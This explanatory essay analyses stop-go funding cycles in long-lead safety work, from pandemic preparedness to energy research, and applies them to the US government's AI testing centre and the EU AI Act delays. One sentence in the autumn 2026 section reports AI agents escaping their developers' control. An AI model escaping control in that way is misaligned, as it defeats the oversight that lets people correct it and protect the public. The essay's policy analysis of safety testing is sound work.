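# Stop-go cycles in long-lead safety investments, and how AI safety commitments might avoid them

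## Why long-lead safety work is started and then dropped

A stop-go cycle is the repeated rapid expansion and cutback of a programme that needs steadier support. It does the most harm to programmes with a long lead time, which is the time between the decision to build a capacity and the day it is ready for use. Safety work often has a long lead time. After a disaster, a government decides to train specialists or equip laboratories, but this takes years, and by then the government has shifted the money to something else. Programmes that study, test and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) are vulnerable to the same cycle.

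Pandemic preparedness is a well-documented case. In 2017 a working group set up by the World Bank put the phrase "panic and neglect" in the title of its report. The World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) reported that the world was still doing too little to fund recommended improvements. COVID-19 arrived within three years. Researchers at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in Think Global Health that international aid for pandemic preparedness totalled $6.5 billion between 1990 and 2021, less than 1% of all health aid.

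The yearly figures, in 2021 dollars, come from *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*: $477 million in 2019, $1,050 million in 2020 and $787 million in 2021. Preparedness aid more than doubled in a year and then lost a quarter of its peak while the pandemic was still going on. (The category includes some emergency items, such as protective equipment and surge staff, so part of that fall may have been harmless.)

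Donors spent far more on the emergency itself, $37.8 billion in 2020 and 2021 according to *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia*. The level at which funding settles afterwards is a better test of neglect than the size of the fall, since donors should stop buying emergency supplies once the emergency ends. Funding has settled at a low level. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) quotes an IHME estimate of $39.1 billion for all health aid in 2025, less than half the 2021 peak and the lowest level in over 15 years. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) uses a narrower measure, direct health aid from the main donor countries, and projects a level 63% below the 2022 peak. It projects cuts of 46.6% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 53.5% for Uganda, both of which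 had an active Ebola outbreak at the time.

The Ebola case is better explained by money following perceived risk than by money following outbreaks. Perceived risk is how dangerous decision-makers and the public believe something is, and it can change even when the danger doesn't. The beliefs that matter here are those of people in donor countries, which were cutting aid of every kind. The danger has not gone away. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, cites modelling that gives roughly a 20% chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 over the next decade. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) puts average future losses from pandemics at over $700 billion a year. The panel had asked in 2021 for $15 billion a year in international funding, and four years later it found that funding had fallen far short.

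American domestic spending on public health preparedness shows a slower version of the pattern. *Public Health Preparedness*, a state-by-state review by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, puts the budget line for state and local preparedness at $940 million in fiscal year 2002, which began weeks after the 11 September attacks. The line peaked at $1,039 million in 2003 and fell to $747 million by 2009. The main grant within it was down to $651 million by 2016, according to Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*, and the companion programme for hospitals had halved from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million. For 2026, *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) gives $735 million for the main grant and $307 million for the hospital programme. None of these figures allows for inflation, so the real decline is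 steeper. The programmes became permanent, which is much better than nothing, but they are much smaller than their founders planned.

### What takes years to build in AI safety

Three kinds of investment are at issue, and each is slow for its own reason.

AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their designers intend, inspect how they reach their outputs, and keep control when something goes wrong. The slow part is training researchers. A doctorate takes around five years, and a new graduate can't usually lead a team. Nemet, Grubler and Kammen write in *Countercyclical energy and climate policy for the U.S.* that energy funding cycles of five to ten years are out of step with the time researchers need to train and gain enough experience to bring an innovation to market.

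Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risk. They matter most for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A competent team can write a single test quickly, but a government or company needs much longer to build evaluation infrastructure, which includes secure computing, staff who know which results to distrust, and agreements under which companies hand over unreleased models. Tests also go out of date as models improve, so the infrastructure has to include a team that keeps making new ones.

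Regulatory capacity is a public body's ability to write rules for AI, check that companies follow them and act when they don't. It takes time to build after a law passes, because the regulator has to hire technical staff in competition with better-paying employers, turn general duties into standards that an inspector can check, and win its first contested cases.

Five years is a reasonable estimate of the lead time for such work, based on judgement rather than measurement. Scott Becker, who heads the Association of Public Health Laboratories, described a similar timescale when he told The Nation's Health that preparedness means getting ready for what is coming in five and ten years.

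### Why support falls away

Anthony Downs, an American economist, gave the classic account of fading attention in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972). His issue-attention cycle has five stages. First, in the pre-problem stage, a problem exists and may worry experts, but the public has not noticed it. Second, a crisis alarms the public, which is also euphorically confident that society can solve the problem. Third, people realise what significant progress would cost. Fourth, public interest gradually declines. Fifth, in the post-problem stage, the issue enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Matthew Cahn's summary of the model).

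*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea on American federal organisations and found that organisational activity peaks during or just after the period of greatest public concern. If AI safety bodies follow this pattern, a body founded at the peak to do long-lead work will spend its first years, when it has least to show, in a period of declining interest.

Psychology makes the stop-go cycle worse. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019), Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, observed that people faced with unlikely but very damaging events tend either to overreact or to underreact massively. They also judge likelihood by how easily an example comes to mind. But some apparent neglect of preparedness is competition from problems whose victims are already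 known. Sands noted that during an Ebola outbreak that had killed more than 500 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, malaria had killed 20,000 there, so an official could reasonably put malaria first.

Successful prevention makes this competition harder to win because it removes the evidence that it was needed. Ashley Fox, who studies the politics of health policy, gives the example of SARS and MERS, two relatives of the COVID-19 virus. Each had killed around 800 people by 2020, and neither had become a pandemic, partly because health authorities worked hard to contain them. Many people remembered only that the dire warnings hadn't come true, and Fox suggests that this falsely reassured them in early 2020. AI evaluation has the same weakness. If a test leads a company to repair a dangerous model before release, no accident follows, and a budget official looking at the record can't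 distinguish that case from one in which the model was safe all along.

Success can also shrink the problem for a time. American cars doubled their miles per gallon between 1975 and 1985. Nemet and colleagues point out that this helped lower oil imports and prices, and probably contributed to the decline in public interest in energy. Federal funding for energy research fell in the same years.

Annual budgets turn a dip in attention into a cut. In American law, authorisation is permission to spend up to an amount, and appropriation is the separate act that provides the money, normally for one year. The two can drift apart: Congress last comprehensively reauthorised its main pandemic preparedness law in 2019, yet it still funds the programmes. A multi-year settlement, which fixes a budget for several years at once, gives opponents fewer occasions to cut. Under annual appropriation a five-year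 project has to win five times, against whatever else seems urgent each year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the CDC's core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and reached $9.2 billion in 2026. For 2027 the administration has proposed $5.5 billion. (Some programmes would move to other agencies. Allowing for that, the cut is about 31%, by the reckoning in Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).)

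Programs can lose money or staff even when they win the yearly budget vote. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would take back more than $12 billion in pandemic-era grants. McKillop and colleagues report that courts blocked this for the states that sued, but the cases were still open at the end of the year. Congress later rejected most of the deep cuts proposed for 2026 and kept the CDC's budget roughly level, but by May 2026 the agency had about 3,600 fewer staff than in late 2024, a drop of about 28%. Trust for America's Health campaigns for larger public health budgets, so its recommendations are unsurprising, but the staffing figure is hard to dispute.

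Governments can also drop long-lead safety work when every official is well informed and far-sighted. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a plan can be the best one available when a government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. For example, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay flood relief. Some people build there anyway, and once the river floods, helping them is the better choice. Because everyone could foresee this, the announcement deterred few of them. The remedy discussed in the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* is a rule that constrains the government's response in advance.

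Research funding has the same structure. A funder promises ten years of steady support to persuade young scientists to specialise. Once they have specialised, the funder can cut the budget and still benefit from their training for a while. Scientists can see that coming, so fewer specialise, and the programme gets less for its money even before any cut. Nemet and colleagues trace the damage from volatile energy funding back to students' choice of what to study.

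A change of decision-maker also makes long-lead work harder to finish. Suppose a testing centre costs 10 a year for five years and is worth 70 once complete (the numbers are invented). After three years only 20 remains to be paid, so anyone who expects to benefit from the completed centre will finish it. A minister who expects to leave office next year would pay 10 and get no credit for the result. This is a conflict between people, whereas in Kydland and Prescott's problem the government's aims never change. But in both cases the plan is no longer the best choice for whoever must carry it out.

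This is why people use commitment devices, which are arrangements made now that make a plan hard or impossible to abandon later. Because circumstances change, many include an escape clause that lets the party making the commitment set it aside under stated conditions. For energy, Nemet and colleagues favour countercyclical funding, which rises by a rule fixed in advance when attention or private spending falls. A trigger, meaning a measurable condition set beforehand, starts the increase. In their proposal, the trigger might be a fall in the oil price.

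### A simple measure of exposure

If funding has the same chance p of ending each year, whatever happened in earlier years, it lasts through one year with probability 1 − p and through a lead time of T years with probability (1 − p)^T.

| Yearly chance of ending (p) | Survives 3 years | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 6% |

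A five-year project with a 10% risk of being dropped each year has a 59% chance of lasting until it is useful, though that risk sounds tolerable to someone drawing up a single year's budget. If the yearly risk is 25%, the chance falls to 24%. A funder who wants an 80% chance of finishing a five-year project needs a yearly risk of about 4.4% or less, and for a ten-year project about 2.2% or less.

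In practice p will not stay constant. If Downs is right, it starts low, while the crisis is fresh, and climbs as interest fades. The chance of finishing is then the product of each year's chance of survival. With risks of 2%, 2%, 10%, 25% and 25%, the project finishes 49% of the time, almost the same as with a steady risk of 12.8%, their average. But more money is wasted, because nearly three-quarters of the failures now come in the last two years, after most of it has been spent.

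Funding rarely stops all at once, so p should include any cut deep enough to break the work, including a loss of staff while the budget stays level. If two funders respond to the same headlines or budget pressure, as the health aid donors of 2025 and 2026 did, adding the second helps less than multiplying their separate probabilities of cutting would suggest.

The formula gives the chance that funding will stop, but it does not show whether funding should stop. Stopping is harmful when perceived risk or the budget has changed but the danger and the usefulness of the work have not. It is justified when new evidence shows that the danger is smaller than people thought, that the work will not reduce it, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

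Even a justified stop has a cost, because circumstances may change again and the work may have to restart. Adjustment cost is the extra cost of growing or shrinking quickly, beyond the cost of operating at the new size. It includes severance and idle equipment when shrinking, and hurried hiring when growing. A funder can limit it by keeping a core team, a reduced staff retained during a lull so that full capacity can return quickly. By paying that team, the funder buys a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a practical step later, such as investing, expanding, suspending or closing.

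## Checking exposure: what has happened to government AI safety bodies

Five questions are a better guide than budget size to how exposed a safety programme is to a stop-go cycle. An outsider can usually answer most of them from public documents.

1. Who can end the programme? List every person or office that could close it, or halt the work it exists to do, without anyone else's agreement. Each name on the list adds risk. An office that has to consent before a closure reduces it.
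2. How often does someone have to renew its money? Count the budget rounds it must survive before its work is ready to use.
3. How many payers does it have, and would they cut at the same time? Two departments that answer to the same finance ministry count as little more than one payer.
4. Does it rest on a statute? A minister can undo what a minister set up. If a law names the body and lists its duties, closing it normally takes another law, although a legislature can also leave the law alone and provide no money.
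5. How long would it take to rebuild? Count from the decision to restart until the day the programme can do its old job, including the time to hire staff, get them security clearance and sign new agreements with companies.

Decision-makers, renewal dates, payers and the law all affect p, the yearly chance that funding ends. Rebuilding time affects how much damage a stop would do. A programme that one official could close tomorrow isn't very exposed if another could rebuild it in a month. There are too few cases to weight the answers, so the checklist produces a description rather than a score.

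### The American centre from 2023 to 2026

The US government tests AI models at a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The centre has had three names in three years.

President Joe Biden's administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Leading AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it. By the end of 2024 the institute had carried out a joint test with its British counterpart before a model's release, which appears in NIST's list of its output. It had also founded an international network of similar bodies. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* dates the network to November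 2024 and counts ten members, nine countries and the European Union. (NIST credits the founding to the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", a name that did not exist until seven months later.)

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the institute was absent from an AI summit in Paris soon afterwards. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that officials had a new name ready and that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported, but also said the centre would keep commercial AI systems secure.

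FedScoop judged at the time that the main role was more or less unchanged. The emphasis did move. The current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It includes assessing foreign AI systems, and also opposing foreign rules that would burden American technology. (The date of this change matters for working out its cause, and some accounts blur it. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, places the restructuring shortly before April 2026, but ten months separated the two.)

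The centre's work grew over the following year. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to test models without exposing confidential data, and by May it had expanded its testing agreements with companies, according to Executive Gov. Its budget stayed small. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the fiscal 2026 appropriation as up to $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

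The leadership trouble began in April 2026. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Mitchell reported on 23 April that, according to the department, officials changed their minds during his onboarding and picked Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said instead that Burns started work on the Monday and the White House forced him out on the Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

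Both accounts put the change in the same week, but they disagree about who made it and whether Burns had really taken up the post. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months, so MeriTalk counts two directors lost within three months. The count is lower on the Commerce Department's version. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to a department official, Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent head. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, was also serving as the centre's acting director.

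Between the two departures, the centre lost some of its freedom to publish. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the order also lets the NSA decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers may submit for government review before release.

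A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, reports that the centre was expected to keep testing models internally, and that some officials complained that the order assigned a new group tasks the centre was already doing.

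Congress began asking about the halt before August, the date ABC News gives. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let the centre continue its work and, as far as possible, publish its research.

ABC News's further claim in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported halt, the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It had finished testing this Chinese model 22 days after the model's release. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Six days after that assessment, the centre and the British institute published a joint study of another Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI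 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

NIST's list of the centre's output also has newer entries. One covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Another sets out practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. A third, open for public comment until 22 February 2027, is a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do a task. The last two use the centre's newest name, so they probably date from October or later, and either could have appeared after the ABC News story.

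Public reporting on American frontier models seems to have stopped. The change is hard to measure from outside, because every evaluation of a named model that NIST has listed since the 2025 renaming is of a Chinese model. The centre tests American models under agreements with their developers, but it had published little about the results even before June 2026.

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. That order explains the centre's newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which it had taken by 12 October.

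The line of command has changed more gradually than the November headlines suggested. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the change began about six months before October, with Lutnick inviting Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre jointly. Budd later wrote to both men, and Gizmodo names Cairncross as one of the officials who ordered the halt in publication.

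In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the move has formally taken place.

### How exposed the centre is

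| Question | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who can end it? | The Commerce Secretary can reorganise it, and White House officials can halt its reports |
| How often does someone renew its money? | Every year |
| How many payers does it have? | One, the federal government |
| Does it rest on a statute? | Not yet, although a House committee has approved a bill |
| How long would rebuilding take? | At least a year for first tests, perhaps five for full capacity |

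These answers are about as bad as a public body can have. The new names, the removal of Burns, the pause in reports and the new reporting line all happened without a vote in Congress. The appropriation of "up to $10 million" is only a ceiling, so the department may spend less. Counting payers also misses the centre's dependence on companies, which give it access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements. If a company withdrew, it would damage the work as surely as a budget cut would.

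The rebuilding time is an estimate. The institute took about a year to get from its founding to a joint test of an unreleased model, with a president's backing and companies willing to cooperate. A restart might be quicker if former staff returned, or slower if they had taken better-paid jobs at the companies whose models they used to test, or if those companies had got used to dealing with the NSA. The upper figure of five years comes from the general lead time for such work.

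Yet the centre has never closed, in spite of those answers. It has kept its main tasks through every change of name, and there is no sign in the reported figures that its appropriation has fallen. One reason may be that it has defenders whom the checklist leaves out. OpenAI asked policymakers to strengthen it. Budd praised it for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. The House committee vote was unanimous. Anyone using the checklist should therefore also ask who would complain if the programme stopped, and whether the officials who could stop it would care. (Support from the companies under test has an obvious drawback, because they may prefer a tester that causes them little trouble.)

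### What drove the setbacks

Three possible explanations imply different patterns. If perceived risk fell, money and attention for AI testing should have fallen across the government. If the change of government was the cause, setbacks should have followed soon after January 2025. If officials had rival priorities, such as secrecy or control over the results, the work should have moved elsewhere or come under new management without shrinking much overall.

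A change of government seems the best explanation for the change of name and purpose in June 2025. The change came less than five months after the inauguration, and Lutnick presented it as a break with his predecessors. Perceived risk still played a part, because an election can replace officials who think AI is very dangerous with officials who think it less so. Unlike the fading of attention in Downs's cycle, this doesn't require anyone to lose interest. A new name is also weak evidence of a setback. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025 without a change of government, and the British institute is much better funded than the American one.

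The events of 2026 came at least fifteen months after the inauguration, and most of them seem to have resulted from rival priorities. If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost the job because of the administration's quarrel with his former employer, Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Nothing in this episode suggests that officials had come to think AI was safer. Fall's resignation is harder to classify. If his appointment really was temporary, the setback was the failure to find a successor, and no public explanation accounts for that.

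The halt in publication points to higher perceived risk. According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack may also help attackers, and agencies with classified systems can study weaknesses that a civilian centre cannot. The centre's task list limits it to leading unclassified evaluations. But the same concern that makes a government want more testing can lead it to give the testing to a different agency, which may leave an existing civilian body worse off.

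By the autumn, public anxiety was growing as reports mounted of AI agents escaping their developers' control. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had still not published a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which they had finalised in August. Also in September, Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. The centre had neither a permanent director nor a larger budget, contrary to what a simple account based on perceived risk would predict.

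This does not refute the idea that money follows perceived risk. Budgets respond slowly, and concern in Congress did produce questions and a bill. The centre is also only one part of the government's testing work. If the NSA and its partners were adding staff while the centre was not growing, total capacity may have grown, as one would expect when public concern is near its peak. Outsiders can't check this because the new process is classified. But the record is evidence against the assumption that rising concern protects existing safety bodies.

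Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the White House could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was needed because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and the centre's leaders had to be nearer to where officials make decisions about AI. This more hopeful reading is plausible, since a testing body isn't much use if nobody in power listens to it, and $10 million a year is a small sum to lose by changing patrons.

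Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such decisions to nonpartisan experts. The checklist raises a different concern, that a body that depends on one president's favour can grow quickly and lose everything at the next election or the next quarrel among his advisers. More money would improve the centre's position only if Congress provided it for several years or wrote the centre into law. Otherwise p would stay the same and the centre would have a larger programme to lose.

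### Delayed duties in the European Union

The European Union had a different kind of setback in 2026, when it postponed duties that its 2024 AI Act places on companies whose AI systems count as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, and those that serve as safety parts in products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties by sixteen months for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and lending, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

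The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start. The European Commission had proposed the delay the previous November, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. Putting the duties in statute helped, because no single official could postpone them. The change took about eight months and needed the consent of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so companies and critics could see it coming and argue about it. The amendment also added a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of people, so it was not a general retreat.

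The postponement delayed obligations, but that alone is not evidence that regulatory capacity was cut. Its effect on long-lead work depends on whether the regulators' staffing also changed, which is unclear. If the European AI Office and the national authorities kept hiring, they gained more than a year to train inspectors before the first cases, and the delay may even have helped them. If finance ministries used the later date as a reason to put off filling posts, the regulators will be as unready in December 2027 as they were in August 2026. Comparing the number of technical posts filled in July 2026 with the number a year later, in the AI Office and in each national authority, would help show which happened.

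A delay can still make the next one more likely. Companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little from it, and those that bet on a postponement were right. As in the flood plain problem, more companies may now wait, and if many are unprepared in late 2027, a second delay will look sensible.

### How much three years can show

The American centre has been open for about three years, which is too short a time to rule out a high annual risk of closure. Even if that risk had been 63%, the centre would have had about a one in twenty chance of lasting this long.

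One crude way to forecast closure is to treat every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then update on three years of survival. This gives a 20% chance of closure in the coming year and a 44% chance of surviving the next five. A known, steady risk of 20% a year would give only a 33% chance of surviving five years. The forecast is higher because p might be very small. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, and someone with good reason to think that governments rarely close small agencies should expect a longer life.

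Counting damage short of closure doesn't help much. If the work broke down in 2026 but not in the two earlier years, the observed rate is one in three, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk runs from about 1% to 91%. It is debatable whether 2026 counts as such a year, since the centre kept testing and publishing without a permanent head. The setbacks also aren't independent, because they all took place under one administration and the same few officials were behind several of them. Much of what outsiders know about those officials' motives comes from anonymous sources.

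Observing more bodies would improve the estimate of closure risk more than watching this one for another year or two. If all ten members of the international network had run such a body for three years and none had closed, a yearly closure risk above about 10% would be hard to believe, provided that the closures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because governments see the same news about AI and several follow Washington's lead.

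## Estimating the cost of a stop: energy research after the oil shocks

Government AI safety bodies are too new for anyone to have measured the damage from a long stop, so the best evidence comes from other fields. Public energy research went through a full stop-go cycle after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and economists have had decades to study the effects on researchers and their output.

### How the money rose and fell

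In 1973 Arab oil exporters imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. Many rich countries responded by spending much more on energy research. American federal energy research had concentrated on fossil fuels and nuclear power, but after the crisis it expanded to include renewable energy and efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History*. *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*, in Issues in Science and Technology, estimates that the American programme of 1975 to 1982 cost $49.9 billion in 2002 dollars, of which $25.6 billion was extra.

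Oil prices fell steeply in the early 1980s, and President Ronald Reagan's administration cut the research budget. Anadon, Gallagher and Holdren, in *Rescue U.S. Energy Innovation*, give two further motives: synthetic fuels were costing more than expected, and officials believed that private companies would do most of the research worth doing. The cut for fiscal year 1982 was 36%, with efficiency and renewable energy each losing more than half their funding while basic energy science gained 4%. The decline continued long after Reagan left office. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs* reports that the department's energy technology budget fell 81%, from $9.9 billion in 1978 to $1.9 billion in 1998, in 2020 dollars.

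Companies did not make up the difference. Anadon and colleagues point out that private energy research peaked around 1985 and later fell to less than half of that peak. In *Underinvestment*, Margolis and Kammen (1999) compared combined public and private spending with the number of American patents whose titles mentioned energy technologies.

| | 1976 | Peak | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy research spending (1996 dollars) | $7.6 billion | $11.9 billion (1979) | $4.3 billion (1996) |
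| Energy patents | 102 | 228 (1981) | 54 (1994) |

Spending on energy research fell 64% from its peak and energy patents fell 76%. Over the same twenty years, American research spending in all fields doubled and the yearly number of patents rose by more than half.

Other countries also cut public energy research. Ten countries did almost all of this research within the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing nations, and their combined budgets for it fell 39% between 1980 and 1995. Japan and Switzerland increased theirs, so cheap oil did not make cuts unavoidable.

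According to the OECD, funding also fell because governments retreated from nuclear research after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and lost confidence that fusion power would arrive soon. An accident evidently doesn't always protect research on the technology that caused it. In April 2026 the OECD reported that its members' public energy research spending had only recently regained its 1981 level, while their total government research spending had nearly tripled after inflation. Energy's share of the total is therefore little more than a third of what it was in 1981.

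In the United States, the recovery began under President George W. Bush, when energy prices rose again and reports warned that the country might fall behind in clean energy. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology policy think tank, counted budget increases in 11 of the previous 15 years, but the budget still had not returned to its starting level.

### How a stop does damage

Much of what a skilled team knows is tacit, or unwritten, and is lost when the staff leave. Grubler and Nemet (2012), in *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation*, review the evidence, most of it from outside energy. The aircraft maker Lockheed dismissed the entire workforce of its TriStar plant, including managers, during a long halt in production. When the plant reopened, each aircraft cost much more to build than before, and costs did not fall with practice as they usually do. The French reactor builder Areva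 may have lost knowledge in a similar way. Its last order before the current generation of reactors came in 1992, and a year into construction, its new reactor at Flamanville was already a year late and 20% over budget.

Keeping written records helps a great deal in preserving know-how. Engineering design firms that archive their old designs and keep their senior staff lose less than 5% of their know-how a year. In the 1980s, American national laboratories closely studied California's new solar thermal plants. Their reports preserved much of the knowledge of how to design and run such plants through fifteen years in which nobody built another commercial one and the federal research programme almost disappeared. But Nemet and colleagues observe that people racing to expand in a boom have little reason to keep good records. During California's wind power boom, operators lost half of what they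 learned from experience within three months.

Grubler and Nemet estimate that industries in which research matters typically lose 10% to 40% of their knowledge a year. If none of it were replaced, 59% would remain after five years at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one. Only part of this loss can be attributed to stops, because the rates include knowledge that has gone out of date, which a fully funded programme also loses. When Grubler and Nemet wrote, no study had separated this obsolescence from the losses caused by stops.

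A stop also shrinks the next generation of researchers, because scientists follow money. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who won energy grants with a matched group. The winners' later publications moved towards the topic of the grant, most of all under ARPA-E, an American agency that tries to attract newcomers to clean energy. Students respond too. In preliminary results, Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, find that when the Energy Department gets less money than expected, fewer people write doctoral dissertations on energy. (Someone who leaves energy research usually does useful work elsewhere, so society loses less than the field does.)

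Popp (2015), in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, found lags of up to ten years between new energy funding and the publications it produced. An official who cuts funding has therefore often left before the result is visible.

Firms that expect another cut hold back their own money. *The impact of public R&D expenditure on business R&D*, an OECD study of 17 countries, found that a dollar of direct support led to $1.70 of research on average, but firms did not add research of their own when they doubted the support would last.

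Estimates of the damage from a stop can easily overlook the loss of administrators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* reports that the Energy Department lost 47% of its grants management staff and 42% of its loan specialists in about a year and a half. With losses like these, a department may struggle to spend the money Congress gives it.

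### Low budgets and unstable budgets

A programme can suffer because it has too little money or because the amount keeps changing. American energy research had both problems in the 1980s, so that decade is a poor guide to which did more harm. The years from 2000 to 2012 are more useful because Congress was increasing the total for much of that time. In *Volatility in federal funding of energy R&D*, Schuelke-Leech (2014) found that funding was still very volatile, both for broad categories such as coal and nuclear power and for narrow ones such as carbon capture. She concluded that volatility "may be as much of a problem" as the level of funding. This conclusion is tentative because she analysed how the government allocated money, not what researchers produced with it.

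FutureGen, a plan to fit carbon capture to a closed coal plant in Illinois, shows how unstable funding can undermine a long project. It received $1 billion from the one-off 2009 economic stimulus, with a deadline attached. In 2015 the Energy Department ended the financing because the builders could not finish in time. The project might have failed even with steadier funding, because costs were rising, private funding was uncertain and environmental groups were suing.

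A small model helps to separate the two kinds of harm. Suppose that a programme loses a fraction δ of its useful knowledge each year and adds new knowledge in proportion to its budget:

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + R(t)

Here K is the stock of knowledge at the end of the year and R is the year's budget. If the loss rate δ is 20% and the budget is a steady 10, the stock settles at 50. If the budget instead alternates between five years at 20 and five years at zero, the stock swings between about 25 and 75, but its average is still 50. With a constant loss rate, the average stock depends only on the average budget, so volatility does no harm unless somebody needs the knowledge during a lull.

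The result is different if knowledge disappears faster during a stop, as it will when staff leave. If the loss rate rises to 40% in the years without money, the average stock drops to 34, a third less for the same spending, and only about 5 remains at the end of each lull. These numbers are invented, and the model ignores the extra cost of growing quickly. Still, it suggests that an uneven budget does little harm if the same people stay in their jobs, but that if it drives them out, the real cost is far higher than the accounts show.

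### How much of the decline the cuts caused

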